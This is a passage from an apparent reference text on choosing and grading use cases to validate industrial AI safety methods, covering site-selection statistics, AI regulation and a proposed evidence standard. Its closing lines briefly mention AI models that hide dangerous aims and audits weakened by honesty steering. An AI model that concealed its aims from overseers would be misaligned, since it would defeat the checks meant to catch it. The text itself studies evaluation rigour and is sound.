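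Researchers often define similarity by features instead, such as industry and size, and the choice of features matters just as much. If nobody recorded the lighting, two factories of the same size in the same industry count as similar even if their lighting differs. Requiring applications to match on more features can lower coverage but never raise it, so a group can report a high figure by using few features and loose limits. A coverage figure means little unless the group publishes its definition of similarity and explains why those features should affect the method.

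### Choosing the cases closest to the rest

If the limit is 10 points, coverage also treats a difference of 1 point like one of 10, and a difference of 11 like one of 50. Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues (2026) avoid such a limit in *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem*. They take each deployment's worst-case difference from the nearest studied case and add up these differences. The best k cases are those with the smallest sum. Computer scientists call this the k-median problem. A company faces the same problem when it decides where to open k warehouses so that they are as close as possible to its customers.

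If the group can afford one use case, it should choose B, which has the smallest sum in the table. With two use cases, each deployment relies on whichever is nearer:

| Pair | Difference from the nearer case, deployments 1 to 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2, 4, 5, 6, 16 | 33 |
| A and C | 2, 4, 9, 7, 3 | 25 |
| B and C | 10, 8, 5, 6, 3 | 32 |

A and C are the best pair, although B is the best single case. B is moderately close to most deployments, but A and C are each very close to some of them, and no deployment is far from both. A group that starts with B and adds a second case later can't get below 32, so it should decide how many use cases it can run before it picks the first.

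Adding up the differences makes sense because companies use the trial to decide whether to install the monitor. Suppose the monitor is only just worth its cost in the nearest use case, and a company's own result could be up to 10 points better or worse. The company could lose 10 points by installing the monitor or miss out on 10 points by not installing it. When both possibilities are equally likely, any way of deciding loses 5 points on average, which is half the difference. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the lowest worst-case average loss companies can achieve is half the average difference. The use cases with the smallest sum of differences therefore also have the smallest worst-case loss.

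One condition is that the differences exceed about 1.25 standard errors. With 1,000 unfamiliar inputs and a detection rate of about 90%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 1 percentage point, so even the smallest difference in the table is large enough. If the differences were smaller, averaging the results of several cases could be better than relying on the nearest one.

Another condition is that results are as likely to improve as to get worse when a company adopts the method. This is doubtful for safety methods, because selection on skill and help from the inventors both raise trial results. Montiel Olea and colleagues leave systematic drops of this kind for future research.

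The group can give some deployments more weight. If deployment 3 stands for four factories instead of one, B and C become the best pair, with a sum of 47, against 48 for A and B and 52 for A and C. The group can also use the sums to decide how many trials to run. The worst-case loss is half the sum, so it is 22.5 points with one use case, 12.5 with two and 10 with all three. If the group counts each trial as equivalent to losing 4 points at one deployment, the totals become 26.5, 20.5 and 22, so two use cases are best.

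The weakest part of the approach is the table of differences. Only the relative sizes of the differences affect which cases are chosen, since doubling every number would still make A and C the best pair, but even relative sizes are hard to judge. In their examples, Montiel Olea and colleagues put all features of the sites on a common scale and calculate the distance between sites. They acknowledge that no way of weighting the features is obviously best, and that the answer is sensitive to the weights. With equal weights, for example, the number of people a factory employs counts as much as its lighting.

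Engineers can better estimate how a method will perform in another factory if they have compared conditions within a use case. If flickering lamps lower the detection rate by up to 12 points and dirty lenses by up to 4, a factory that differs in both respects could have a detection rate about 16 points higher or lower, assuming the two effects add up.

### Three other ways to choose deliberately

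In Egami and Lee's synthetic purposive sampling, researchers choose sites so that a weighted average of them, rather than the nearest single case, resembles each site they leave out. For example, an average of a factory with steady lamps and one with severe flicker could represent a factory with moderate flicker. This works if the monitor's performance declines evenly as flicker increases. If the monitor works normally up to some level of flicker and then fails completely, the average will be wrong for many of the factories in between.

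A third approach starts from what researchers already believe about each site. In *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024) specify their best guess of the effect at each site, how uncertain they are about it, and how closely it is related to the effects at other sites. For each possible set of sites, they then simulate trial results, update their beliefs about all the sites and work out which decisions would follow. They choose the set that leads to the best decisions on average.

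This method favours sites that are informative about places where the right decision is still unclear. If the monitor is almost certain to be worthwhile in clean, well-lit factories, the group has little reason to run a trial to find out how well it works there. A company that wants to showcase a safety method would probably choose such a factory.

Gechter and colleagues applied their approach to a programme that trains migrant workers and their families in South Asia to send money home by phone. Each site was a migration route between two districts. An earlier trial took place on a route in Bangladesh that looked especially promising because it was long and the families at home were poor. For two new trials in Bangladesh, the expected benefit of choosing the worst pair of routes was only 13% of that of choosing the best pair. In Pakistan, the best pair was only 8% better than the worst,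 because the right decision was already fairly clear for many routes.

Montiel Olea and colleagues compared the three approaches on 41 routes in Bangladesh, using 13 features of each. For a single trial, the k-median method and synthetic purposive sampling chose the same route, which was close to average on most features. The Bayesian method of Gechter and colleagues chose one that was outside the middle half of the routes on 10 of the 13 features. For two trials, each approach chose a different pair, and the pair from synthetic purposive sampling left out the route it had chosen for a single trial, just as the best pair in the monitor example leaves out B. Since nobody has run trials on all 41 routes, the comparison doesn't show which choice was right.

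Bouyamourn's approach is for target populations that differ from the list of available sites. Researchers name the direction in which they expect the population to differ, such as towards poorer schools. A program then finds the shift in that direction that would make the current selection least representative, finds a selection that would be more representative under that shift, and repeats both steps until it can't improve the selection. The group with the monitor could name a shift towards worse lighting and fewer specialists, and would then select more factories with those conditions than it would need to represent its current list.

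### Does deliberate choice beat random choice?

Random sampling requires a list of applications but no knowledge of the moderators. Unmeasured features balance out on average, and the lower bounds and prediction intervals for a small number of use cases assume random draws. For this reason, the article on the survey software *spsurvey* calls a sample representative only if a random mechanism selected the sites. A group that chooses use cases deliberately cannot justify these calculations by random selection and relies instead on its judgement of what makes applications similar.

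Random selection gives balance on average, which is little help to a group that draws only six cases. If a fifth of all applications are outdoors, six random draws will include none of them 26% of the time. In the monitor example, a random pair has an average sum of 30, compared with 25 for the best pair.

In the study of money transfers, a trial on one randomly chosen route brought almost no benefit, and even with more routes the benefit stayed well below the optimum. However, Gechter and colleagues combined random choice with a crude rule of introducing the programme everywhere if the average effect exceeded its cost and nowhere if it didn't. They also measured the benefit using the same beliefs that their own method used to choose sites, so their method was bound to rank first. Their most useful result for industrial programmes may be that choosing the most promising routes and applying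 the same rule did even worse than random choice, and in Bangladesh led to a net loss with one or two routes.

Bouyamourn compared the methods on data from real trials, where the effects at all sites were known. One trial had tested smaller classes at 75 schools in Tennessee. Bouyamourn let each method choose from 40 schools and used the other 35 as the target, after making them more disadvantaged by a set amount. The other trial had offered small loans in rural Morocco. There, each method chose six of the matched pairs of villages, and the target gave extra weight to villages with little market potential. The table shows the average error in the predicted effect, with shifts measured in standard deviations:

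| Method | Tennessee, no shift (test points) | Tennessee, shift of 2 | Morocco, no shift (dirhams a year) | Morocco, shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named shift | 0.40 | 2.21 | 82 | 1,660 |
| k-median | 0.37 | 6.95 | 84 | 3,611 |
| Synthetic purposive | 1.91 | 4.79 | 244 | 3,771 |
| Stratified random | 2.58 | 4.15 | 1,239 | 4,538 |
| Random | 1.63 | 7.30 | 1,332 | 3,716 |

Stratified random sampling means dividing the list into groups with similar features and drawing at random within each group.

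Random choice was the worst method in Tennessee whenever the target population shifted. Without a shift, it did better there than stratified and synthetic purposive sampling, and in Morocco it ranked in the middle after a shift of 2. The k-median method was excellent when the available schools resembled the target population. When they didn't, it was almost as bad as random choice, because it had picked the schools closest to the wrong population. Choosing cases carefully therefore doesn't make up for specifying the wrong target population.

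The named-shift method performed best after every shift, but Bouyamourn had told it the true direction. Bouyamourn says more simulations are needed to see what happens when researchers name the wrong direction. For example, a group could prepare for worse lighting and then find that operators are less attentive.

Random choice has also beaten an optimised design. *AExGym* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used data from seven trials of small loans in different countries. The task was to study a few sites and then predict whether the loans would help or harm at the others. The paper compared choosing sites at random with D-optimal design, a classical method that picks sites to measure each feature's influence as precisely as possible. Random choice gave more correct predictions, and its lead grew with the number of sites because the D-optimal design stopped improving.

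Wang and colleagues found this surprising and didn't establish the cause. One possible explanation is that D-optimal design tends to favour sites with extreme features, which is efficient if effects change linearly between the extremes but misleading otherwise. Wang and colleagues didn't test any of the four deliberate selection methods described above, so their result is evidence only against D-optimal design.

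If the group has good evidence about the main moderators and can study only a handful of use cases, it should choose them deliberately, and pick at random between equally suitable factories so that it doesn't simply take the most convenient one. If it can study several dozen use cases, or can only guess at the moderators, choosing at random is safer. In either case, it can add a typical or a hard use case to test its explanation of why the method works.

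### When companies refuse

Choosing companies carefully is of little use if they won't take part. Education researchers plan for refusals because, as Olsen notes, sites often opt out of trials. The software package *sitepickR* is designed to keep the sample balanced against the population even when some sites decline. Abt Global's *A Design-Based Approach to Improve External Validity in Welfare Policy Evaluations* (2016) describes a balanced sampling method that doesn't require random draws and allows for many refusals.

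When a chosen site declines to take part, the usual remedy is to replace it with one that has similar features. If a dimly lit factory without specialists declines, the group asks another one like it instead of accepting a well-lit factory that wants to join. But the replacement is more willing to take part, so it may still differ from the first factory in features that nobody recorded.

The k-median approach helps because it separates the cases that researchers can study from the deployments they want to reach. A company that refuses a trial still counts as a deployment to reach. If the company with use case C refuses, the group's best remaining pair is A and B, and the sum of the differences rises from 25 to 33. Most deployments are still close to a studied case, but the difference for deployment 5 rises from 3 points to 16. The group can therefore recommend the monitor for the first four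 deployments and warn the fifth to run its own test.

Montiel Olea and colleagues also allow sites with identical recorded features to differ by some fixed amount. The group could add 5 points to every difference for a deployment whose owner refused, to allow for whatever caused the refusal. This adds the same amount to every possible choice of cases, so it wouldn't change which cases are best, but it would make the group's prediction for that deployment more cautious.

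Some companies refuse to take part only because they don't want to share data. Such a company might agree to run the monitor itself from written instructions and report only the numbers of detections, misses and false alarms. The group would have to trust the company's labels, but it would learn something about a factory that would otherwise be left out.

Sometimes it is better to narrow the target population. Gechter and colleagues only considered routes with enough migrants and with survey partners nearby, and argued that anyone running the programme later would face the same limits. Similarly, a factory that has nobody to help with a trial may have nobody to install the monitor. The group can exclude such factories from its target population as long as it also excludes them from its recommendation.

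### Choosing inputs within a use case

A full list of companies is hard to compile, but within a use case the operational design domain lists the operating conditions, so engineers can choose inputs from all of them. Five conditions with four levels each, such as four kinds of lighting and four thicknesses of steel, produce 1,024 combinations, which is usually too many to test. But engineers can pick 16 combinations that pair every level of each condition exactly once with every level of each other condition. Testing these can reveal a weakness that appears only when dim light and thick steel occur together, but it may miss one that requires three conditions at once.

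A test set of this kind shows where the monitor fails but not how often it will fail in operation, because the 16 combinations aren't equally common. To estimate the failure rate, the group needs inputs from real operation, ideally from hours drawn at random over a whole year. An archive of images that someone saved because they looked interesting would be a poor substitute.

A random sample of operating hours contains few examples of rare hazards. Suppose the company with the delivery vans tests its monitor on 1,000 unfamiliar inputs, and snow accounts for 1% of them in operation. A random sample would include about ten inputs with snow. If the monitor detected five of them, the margin of error on its detection rate for snow would be about 31 percentage points either way. If the company deliberately collects 300 inputs with snow and 700 without, that margin falls to about 6 points, while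 the margin for the other inputs rises only from 1.7 to 2.0 points.

The overall result then needs correcting. Suppose the monitor detects 50% of the unfamiliar inputs with snow and 92% of the others. It detects 79% of the whole test set, but this figure is far too low for normal operation because the test set contains 30 times too much snow. The company should weight each result by its share in operation:

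**0.99 × 92% + 0.01 × 50% = 91.6%**

Survey statisticians routinely give some members of a population a higher chance of selection and correct for it afterwards. RDocumentation's *spsurvey* page lists unequal chances of selection among the designs the package supports.

If the company isn't sure how common snow is, it can calculate the overall detection rate for a range of possible shares. If snow made up 5% of the unfamiliar inputs, the rate would be 90%. The false alarm rate needs its own weights, based on familiar inputs, because snow could account for 1% of the unfamiliar inputs and a much smaller share of the familiar ones.

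The company should publish the result for snow as well as the weighted average. The overall rate of 91.6% does not show that the monitor misses half of the unfamiliar inputs in snow, which a company that delivers in northern Norway needs to know. Rare conditions can also account for a large share of serious accidents, so a safety requirement may have to set a separate minimum for each hazard.

Some hazards are so rare or dangerous that engineers have to stage or simulate them. This is a reasonable way to achieve coverage, much as toxicologists pick reference chemicals of every potency. But simulated snow may be easier or harder to detect than real snow. Even a few dozen real examples can reveal a large difference. The group should keep results from real examples separate from results from staged or simulated ones.

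### Keeping some use cases unseen

Developers who can see every use case will adapt their method to all of them, often without meaning to. They choose an alarm threshold that works in the factories they know, or fix a fault that only one of those factories has. Holding back some images from the same factories wouldn't reveal this, so the group has to hold back whole use cases.

A project that chooses nine use cases, for example, could draw three at random and ask an independent organisation to hold their data. The developers work with the other six and then fix the method, including the instructions for adapting it to a new site. These should limit the number of local images and the hours of an engineer's time that the adaptation may use. The independent organisation then follows these instructions for the three remaining use cases and publishes the results, whatever they are.

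The developers can use the held-back cases only once. If the monitor fails in one and they repair the monitor, that case becomes part of development, and they need a new one to test whether the repair works elsewhere.

When there are so few cases, holding some back for testing gives only weak evidence. Three successes out of three random draws give a 95% lower bound of only 37% on the share of applications in which the monitor succeeds, compared with 61% for six out of six. If developers can adapt the method by following fixed rules, they can tune it on eight of the nine cases, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this until every case has been used for testing, which gives nine results instead of three. This doesn't work if the inventors shaped the method itself after looking at all nine cases, because every test case has then already influenced the design.

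The group can also use held-back cases to check whether it understands its moderators. Before the independent organisation starts testing, the group should predict the detection rate in each held-back case from the other results and its list of moderators. Suppose it predicts between 80% and 92% for a dimly lit factory, and the monitor achieves 65%. Either the group has underestimated the effect of lighting or something else about the factory matters. Its estimates of how much other use cases differ from deployments are then probably too small as well, and it should revise them before recommending the monitor.

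## What do current AI rules ask for, and what should a standard add?

Under the European Union's AI Act, European guidance on AI in aviation and an international specification for AI in cars, companies should test a product on data that suit it. None of these documents requires people who recommend a safety method to show that it works outside the cases they tried, although the specification for cars comes fairly close.

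### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or works inside a medical device. The European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the Act's current wording, requires the data for training and testing these systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

The article gives no number or test for "sufficiently". What counts as sufficient depends on the system's intended purpose, and the data must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use it. Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must also state their assumptions about what the data represent and identify gaps that prevent compliance. These requirements resemble the definition of a representative set of use cases, which also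 needs a named target and a statement of what is missing, but Article 10 concerns the data for one product.

Suppose a company builds the invented monitor into a device it sells for reading X-rays. The company would have to show that its test images suit the hospitals where doctors will use the device. If the monitor also learns from images, those images would probably fall under the same duty. This evidence wouldn't show whether the monitor works in another company's device, and Article 10 doesn't require anyone to check this.

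The duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers postponed the dates in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. If a company follows a harmonised European standard, authorities presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act, so these standards will largely determine what "sufficiently representative" means in practice. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

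The Act may not apply to the monitor's factories. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The regulation's introduction excludes systems that deal only with "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations". A camera that checks only the appearance of welds would therefore not count as a safety component, but one intended to prevent injuries from weak joints might.

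*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* also stops the full high-risk rules from applying directly to machines. Instead, the Commission has to write matching requirements into the machinery rules. Cars and aircraft were already treated this way, so the requirements of their own regulators and industries matter most for them.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021 and extended it in March 2024 to systems that make decisions under human oversight. The guidance includes objectives that data be complete and representative and that models keep working on new data. EASA also listed areas where nobody yet knew a practical way to show that a system meets these objectives, and commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to look for one.

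In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tried a range of checking methods on three use cases: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, spotting damage on aircraft, and helping drones avoid collisions. They tested methods first on small practice datasets, then on larger ones they knew well, and finally on the aviation data.

The researchers identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative, but no method they tested could isolate even some of them. The methods gave some useful information about tables and images, but none about speech. Experts had to interpret the results every time, and no single tool was enough for any problem.

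The team also tested generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The bounds were precise enough to be useful for networks of moderate size but inconclusive for deep networks.

MLEAP therefore produced the kind of evidence people need before recommending a method, including evidence of where it stops working. However, MLEAP was a research project, and its report is explicitly not prescriptive. A company applying for approval has to provide evidence about its own data and model, but EASA's guidance doesn't require the inventor of a checking method to show where that method works.

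### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a British Standards Institution (BSI) guide, applies much of the specification to one example, a camera system that recognises road signs in the UK.

In the example, the system must correctly detect stop signs in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of a sign. The developers translate this requirement into a score for the neural network and then into requirements for its data. The images must resemble those from the vehicle's own camera, show signs found on UK roads, and cover every workable combination of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction.

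The roughly 52,000 available images come from Germany. The developers remove signs that UK drivers never see, check that the two cameras are comparable, and add artificial rain because too few pictures show heavy rain. People outside the development team then build a separate verification set, with extra images of difficult combinations such as an obscured sign in fog and low light.

This is a careful way to reuse data from another country, but it works only if somebody lists the relevant differences. None of the five example requirements for the data covers which side of the road people drive on. Germans drive on the right, so British stop signs will usually appear on the opposite side of the picture from German ones.

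ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to justify that their chosen AI methods can meet the safety requirements, and to argue that their design and development measures are effective. But the argument only has to cover the product at hand, and developers can use past success elsewhere as part of it. In Hawkins's example, the developers choose a type of detector that has worked in automated driving before. They start from a network built for an autonomous truck because the truck and their own vehicle encounter similar scenes. In both cases, they predict that something from earlier work will carry over to their vehicle.

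The developers then use a tool called DeepCert to measure how much artificial haze the detector can tolerate, and treat haze as a stand-in for fog. The paper that introduced DeepCert describes it as a tool for image classifiers, which name what a picture shows, whereas a sign detector also has to find where the sign is. A standard for safety methods would require an argument that DeepCert's results also hold for detectors, and that artificial haze affects detectors as real fog does.

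| Text | Status in late 2026 | Evidence about the product's data | Evidence about the safety method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Law, with duties starting in December 2027 | Required | Not required |
| EASA's guidance | Guidance for applicants | Expected | Not required, though MLEAP collected some |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Industry specification | Required | An argument for one product |

### Why rules for products are not enough

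Even if every company has to show that its own product is safe, evidence about safety methods in general is still needed, because companies use these methods to produce the evidence about their products. If a test generator misses half of the situations in which a car fails, the car can pass its tests and comply with the rules on data while remaining dangerous. The company can't discover this from the test results, because that generator produced the tests.

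Notified bodies, the independent organisations that check products under EU law, will have the same difficulty. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) finds that these bodies have not yet accepted any concrete, systematic way to assess AI safety components, as they have for ordinary software. It recommends a structured safety argument with precise claims that an assessor can check one at a time. Such an argument will often include a claim that some monitor or testing tool works. The assessor then has no agreed standard for deciding whether six trials at other companies are good evidence for that claim.

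### Recent proposals for evidence about AI

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gathers published test results for AI models and shows what is missing from each. It covers about 102,000 results from 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups.

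The cards place each score on a path from a family of benchmarks down to a single measure, so readers can trace an average to its parts. Industrial programmes could publish a similar path from their average to the use case, system, test condition and measure. The cards also draw on existing databases, because researchers have seldom adopted documentation that they have to fill in by hand.

But the cards can show only published information, so they omit any trial that a company abandoned without publishing anything. The cards have a field for linking to a plan registered before the test, but Reuel and colleagues found it empty for every benchmark.

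*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) has 33 guidelines for experiments that randomly give some people access to an AI system and compare them with people who don't have it. It includes a template for claims, in which researchers have to name the population, the comparison, the size of the effect and the period, and state that any broader claim needs more evidence. A claim that doesn't fit the template is usually too broad.

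For the monitor, such a claim might be that over six months at indoor weld stations with trained operators, adding the monitor raised the share of faulty welds caught from 92% to 96%, compared with the existing inspection. "Validated on industrial use cases" doesn't fit the template because it includes no comparison or effect.

The guidelines also link the strength of a claim to how far others can check it. Researchers might only disclose what they did, or they might share their data and code, have an independent party verify the work, or have other teams repeat it. Nobody has tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

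Mukundan and colleagues propose a "validity case" for institutions that use AI to make claims about people, such as an employer who scores applicants. The institution states its claim, the evidence and the limits. If the evidence proves inadequate, the institution has to narrow the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions. An applicant doesn't have to prove the score is wrong. A similar rule for safety methods would put the burden of proof on whoever recommends the method, and companies that had installed it would hear about later failures. Mukundan and colleagues also warn against combining everything into one overall score, since strong evidence on one point can hide a serious weakness on another.

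Audits need similar rules for when evidence expires. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) derived 43 requirements from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable. The practitioners also added a requirement the earlier studies missed, about components from outside suppliers. This matters for monitors because a supplier can change the underlying model without telling the factory. Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet evaluated the requirements in real audits.

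These proposals mostly concern evidence about an AI system or its effects on people, but several of their ideas would also work for claims about safety methods.

### A standard that grades claims

This standard is this reference's own synthesis, and no standards body has adopted it. It grades claims rather than methods, because the evidence for one claim about a method can be strong while the evidence for another is weak. For example, there might be good evidence that the monitor detects unfamiliar images and almost none that it prevents injuries.

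| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Feasible in one case | One documented trial in a realistic application, including who installed the method, how long it took and what went wrong |
| Effective in the cases studied | A comparison with current practice in every case that the group started, using measures chosen in advance and inputs that nobody used for tuning |
| Effective in a described class | The same comparison in cases that represent a named target population, with some cases held back from the inventors and run by other people |
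| Effective in general | Evidence of this quality from several very different classes, and an explanation of the method that correctly predicted results in a new class |

Many industrial trials, such as the POLARIS trial, already support a feasibility claim. The comparison of Air Liquide's counting errors with and without NeuralDE supports a claim that NeuralDE was effective in one case.

The standard sets no minimum number of use cases for a claim about a class, because a fixed number would encourage groups to choose easy ones. A group that draws its cases at random reports the lower bound or prediction interval, while a group that chooses them deliberately explains why they cover the class. Adopters can then decide whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable for their purpose.

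Few safety methods could support a general claim today. Simple uncertainty scores for ordering test inputs probably come closest, but their trials used public datasets, so they lack evidence from a range of companies. IRT SystemX would also need such evidence to support its claim that companies could apply its methodology "to any business".

Every claim above feasibility also needs a report that others can check. Here is how the report might look for the invented monitor, if all its use cases were weld inspection:

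| Item in the report | Entry for the monitor |
|---|---|
| Cases approached and refused | 26 companies approached, 18 refused, mostly for lack of staff time |
| Cases dropped | One company withdrew after a month and gave no reason |
| Cases failed | In one factory the monitor rejected nearly every image |
| Selection rule | The first companies to accept |
| Funding and interests | Four of the companies paid for the project, and the inventors plan to sell the monitor |
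| Moderators | Lighting, clean lenses, operators' authority to stop the line |
| Results per case | Detection rates of 81%, 85%, 91%, 91%, 96% and 96% in the other six factories, each with its false alarm rate |
| Applicability domain | Indoor stations with fixed cameras, with little evidence on flickering lamps |
| Changes that trigger retesting | A new detector, camera or type of lamp, or a supplier's update to the model |

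Commercial interests matter even in careful projects. Numalis, one of the three organisations behind MLEAP, sells a tool based on abstract interpretation, one of the families of methods that the project assessed. The report describes each organisation's business, so readers can take this interest into account.

### What the monitor's developers could claim

The fuller report weakens the case for the monitor. With six successes out of six, the lower bound on its success rate was 61%. Including the failed factory lowers it to 48%, and counting the company that withdrew as a second failure lowers it to 40%. Even this bound applies at best to companies that would volunteer.

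The report supports a feasibility claim. If the group also compared the monitor with each factory's existing inspection, it could claim that the monitor was effective in six of the seven factories that completed the trial. It could not yet make a claim about weld inspection in general, because it recruited the first companies that accepted and its own engineers installed the monitor at every site. The proposal to use the monitor for "all visual inspection and driving systems" goes far beyond the evidence.

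A modest claim can still help adopters. Engineers at a factory with fixed cameras and steady lamps would learn that the monitor is worth a trial. They would also know what to check first, because the report describes the factory where the monitor rejected nearly everything. To move up to a class claim, the group would need to choose new factories that cover the moderators and have other engineers install the monitor from written instructions.

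Research funders are in the best position to introduce such a standard. They can require a programme to open a public register before it chooses its use cases, and to record each company there as the programme approaches it. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers already have to argue that their measures are effective. In a future edition, standards bodies could also ask them to state the grade of any outside evidence they rely on, and could do the same in the European standards still in preparation.

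### Objections to the standard

Cost is the most obvious problem. Owotogbe and colleagues note that thorough robustness tests already need a lot of computing power and infrastructure, and trials in several companies would add to this. The grades help because a group pays only for the claim it wants to make, and listing refusals and failures costs very little. Larger programmes can also afford to do more, since a typical validation study in toxicology costs about 1% of what Confiance.ai spent. But a small university group may never be able to afford a class claim, however good its method is. Large companies would then collect the higher grades, and buyers could wrongly conclude that the small group's method is worse. Public funding for shared trials would reduce this unfairness but not remove it.

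Companies will also object that the report exposes their secrets, but most of it can be anonymous. An independent organisation can hold the names and check the entries, while the public sees only numbers, broad descriptions and results. Anonymity works for weld inspection, where there are hundreds of factories, but it works badly in small industries, where a description like "a European maker of large passenger jets" identifies Airbus. Descriptions vague enough to protect such a company may leave out the moderator that an adopter needs to know. Some firms will refuse to take part if their failures go on record at all, so the rule could make the remaining volunteers even less typical.

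If the standard leads to a public set of reference cases, developers will tune their methods to those cases. The open competition on Renault's welds drew more than a thousand submissions, and with that many attempts some will do well by luck. If a useless change to a monitor has a 5% chance of passing a test, a developer who tries 20 such changes has a 64% chance that at least one passes. Keeping some cases secret, limiting the number of attempts and publishing how many each developer made would all help. Developers would still learn a little about the secret cases from every result. Replacing them regularly means continually finding companies willing to supply new ones, and the supply could run out quickly in a field with few companies.

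Rapid change in AI models is harder to deal with. If a trial takes a year and the company replaces its model every three months, the results describe a model several versions old. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that AI systems change faster than experiments usually run. The list of changes that trigger retesting partly solves this, because engineers can often rerun reference cases instead of the full trial.

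Companies can also monitor a system during operation for signs that its safety argument may no longer hold. Locherer and colleagues describe indicators for this purpose. For a system that detects people, an indicator could be five missed detections in successive frames. Identifying a missed detection requires another way of knowing that a person was there, such as a second sensor. For methods that depend closely on one model, a class claim may expire before it is useful.

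The last objection is that people could be hurt if a useful method isn't used until it has been graded. The standard limits only what developers may claim about a method, and doesn't forbid anyone from using it. A factory that keeps its human inspectors and adds the monitor as an extra check risks little more than false alarms, so evidence of feasibility may be enough, but a factory that wants to replace its inspectors should wait for a class claim. Caution also has benefits because safety methods can do harm, as honesty steering did when it made audits less successful.

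Buyers and insurers may turn the grades into minimum requirements. Developers of a new method would then have trouble finding companies to use it, and without that use the method can't earn a better grade. The problem is worst for dangers that researchers can't study realistically, such as AI models that hide dangerous aims, because methods for detecting these dangers may never earn a class claim.
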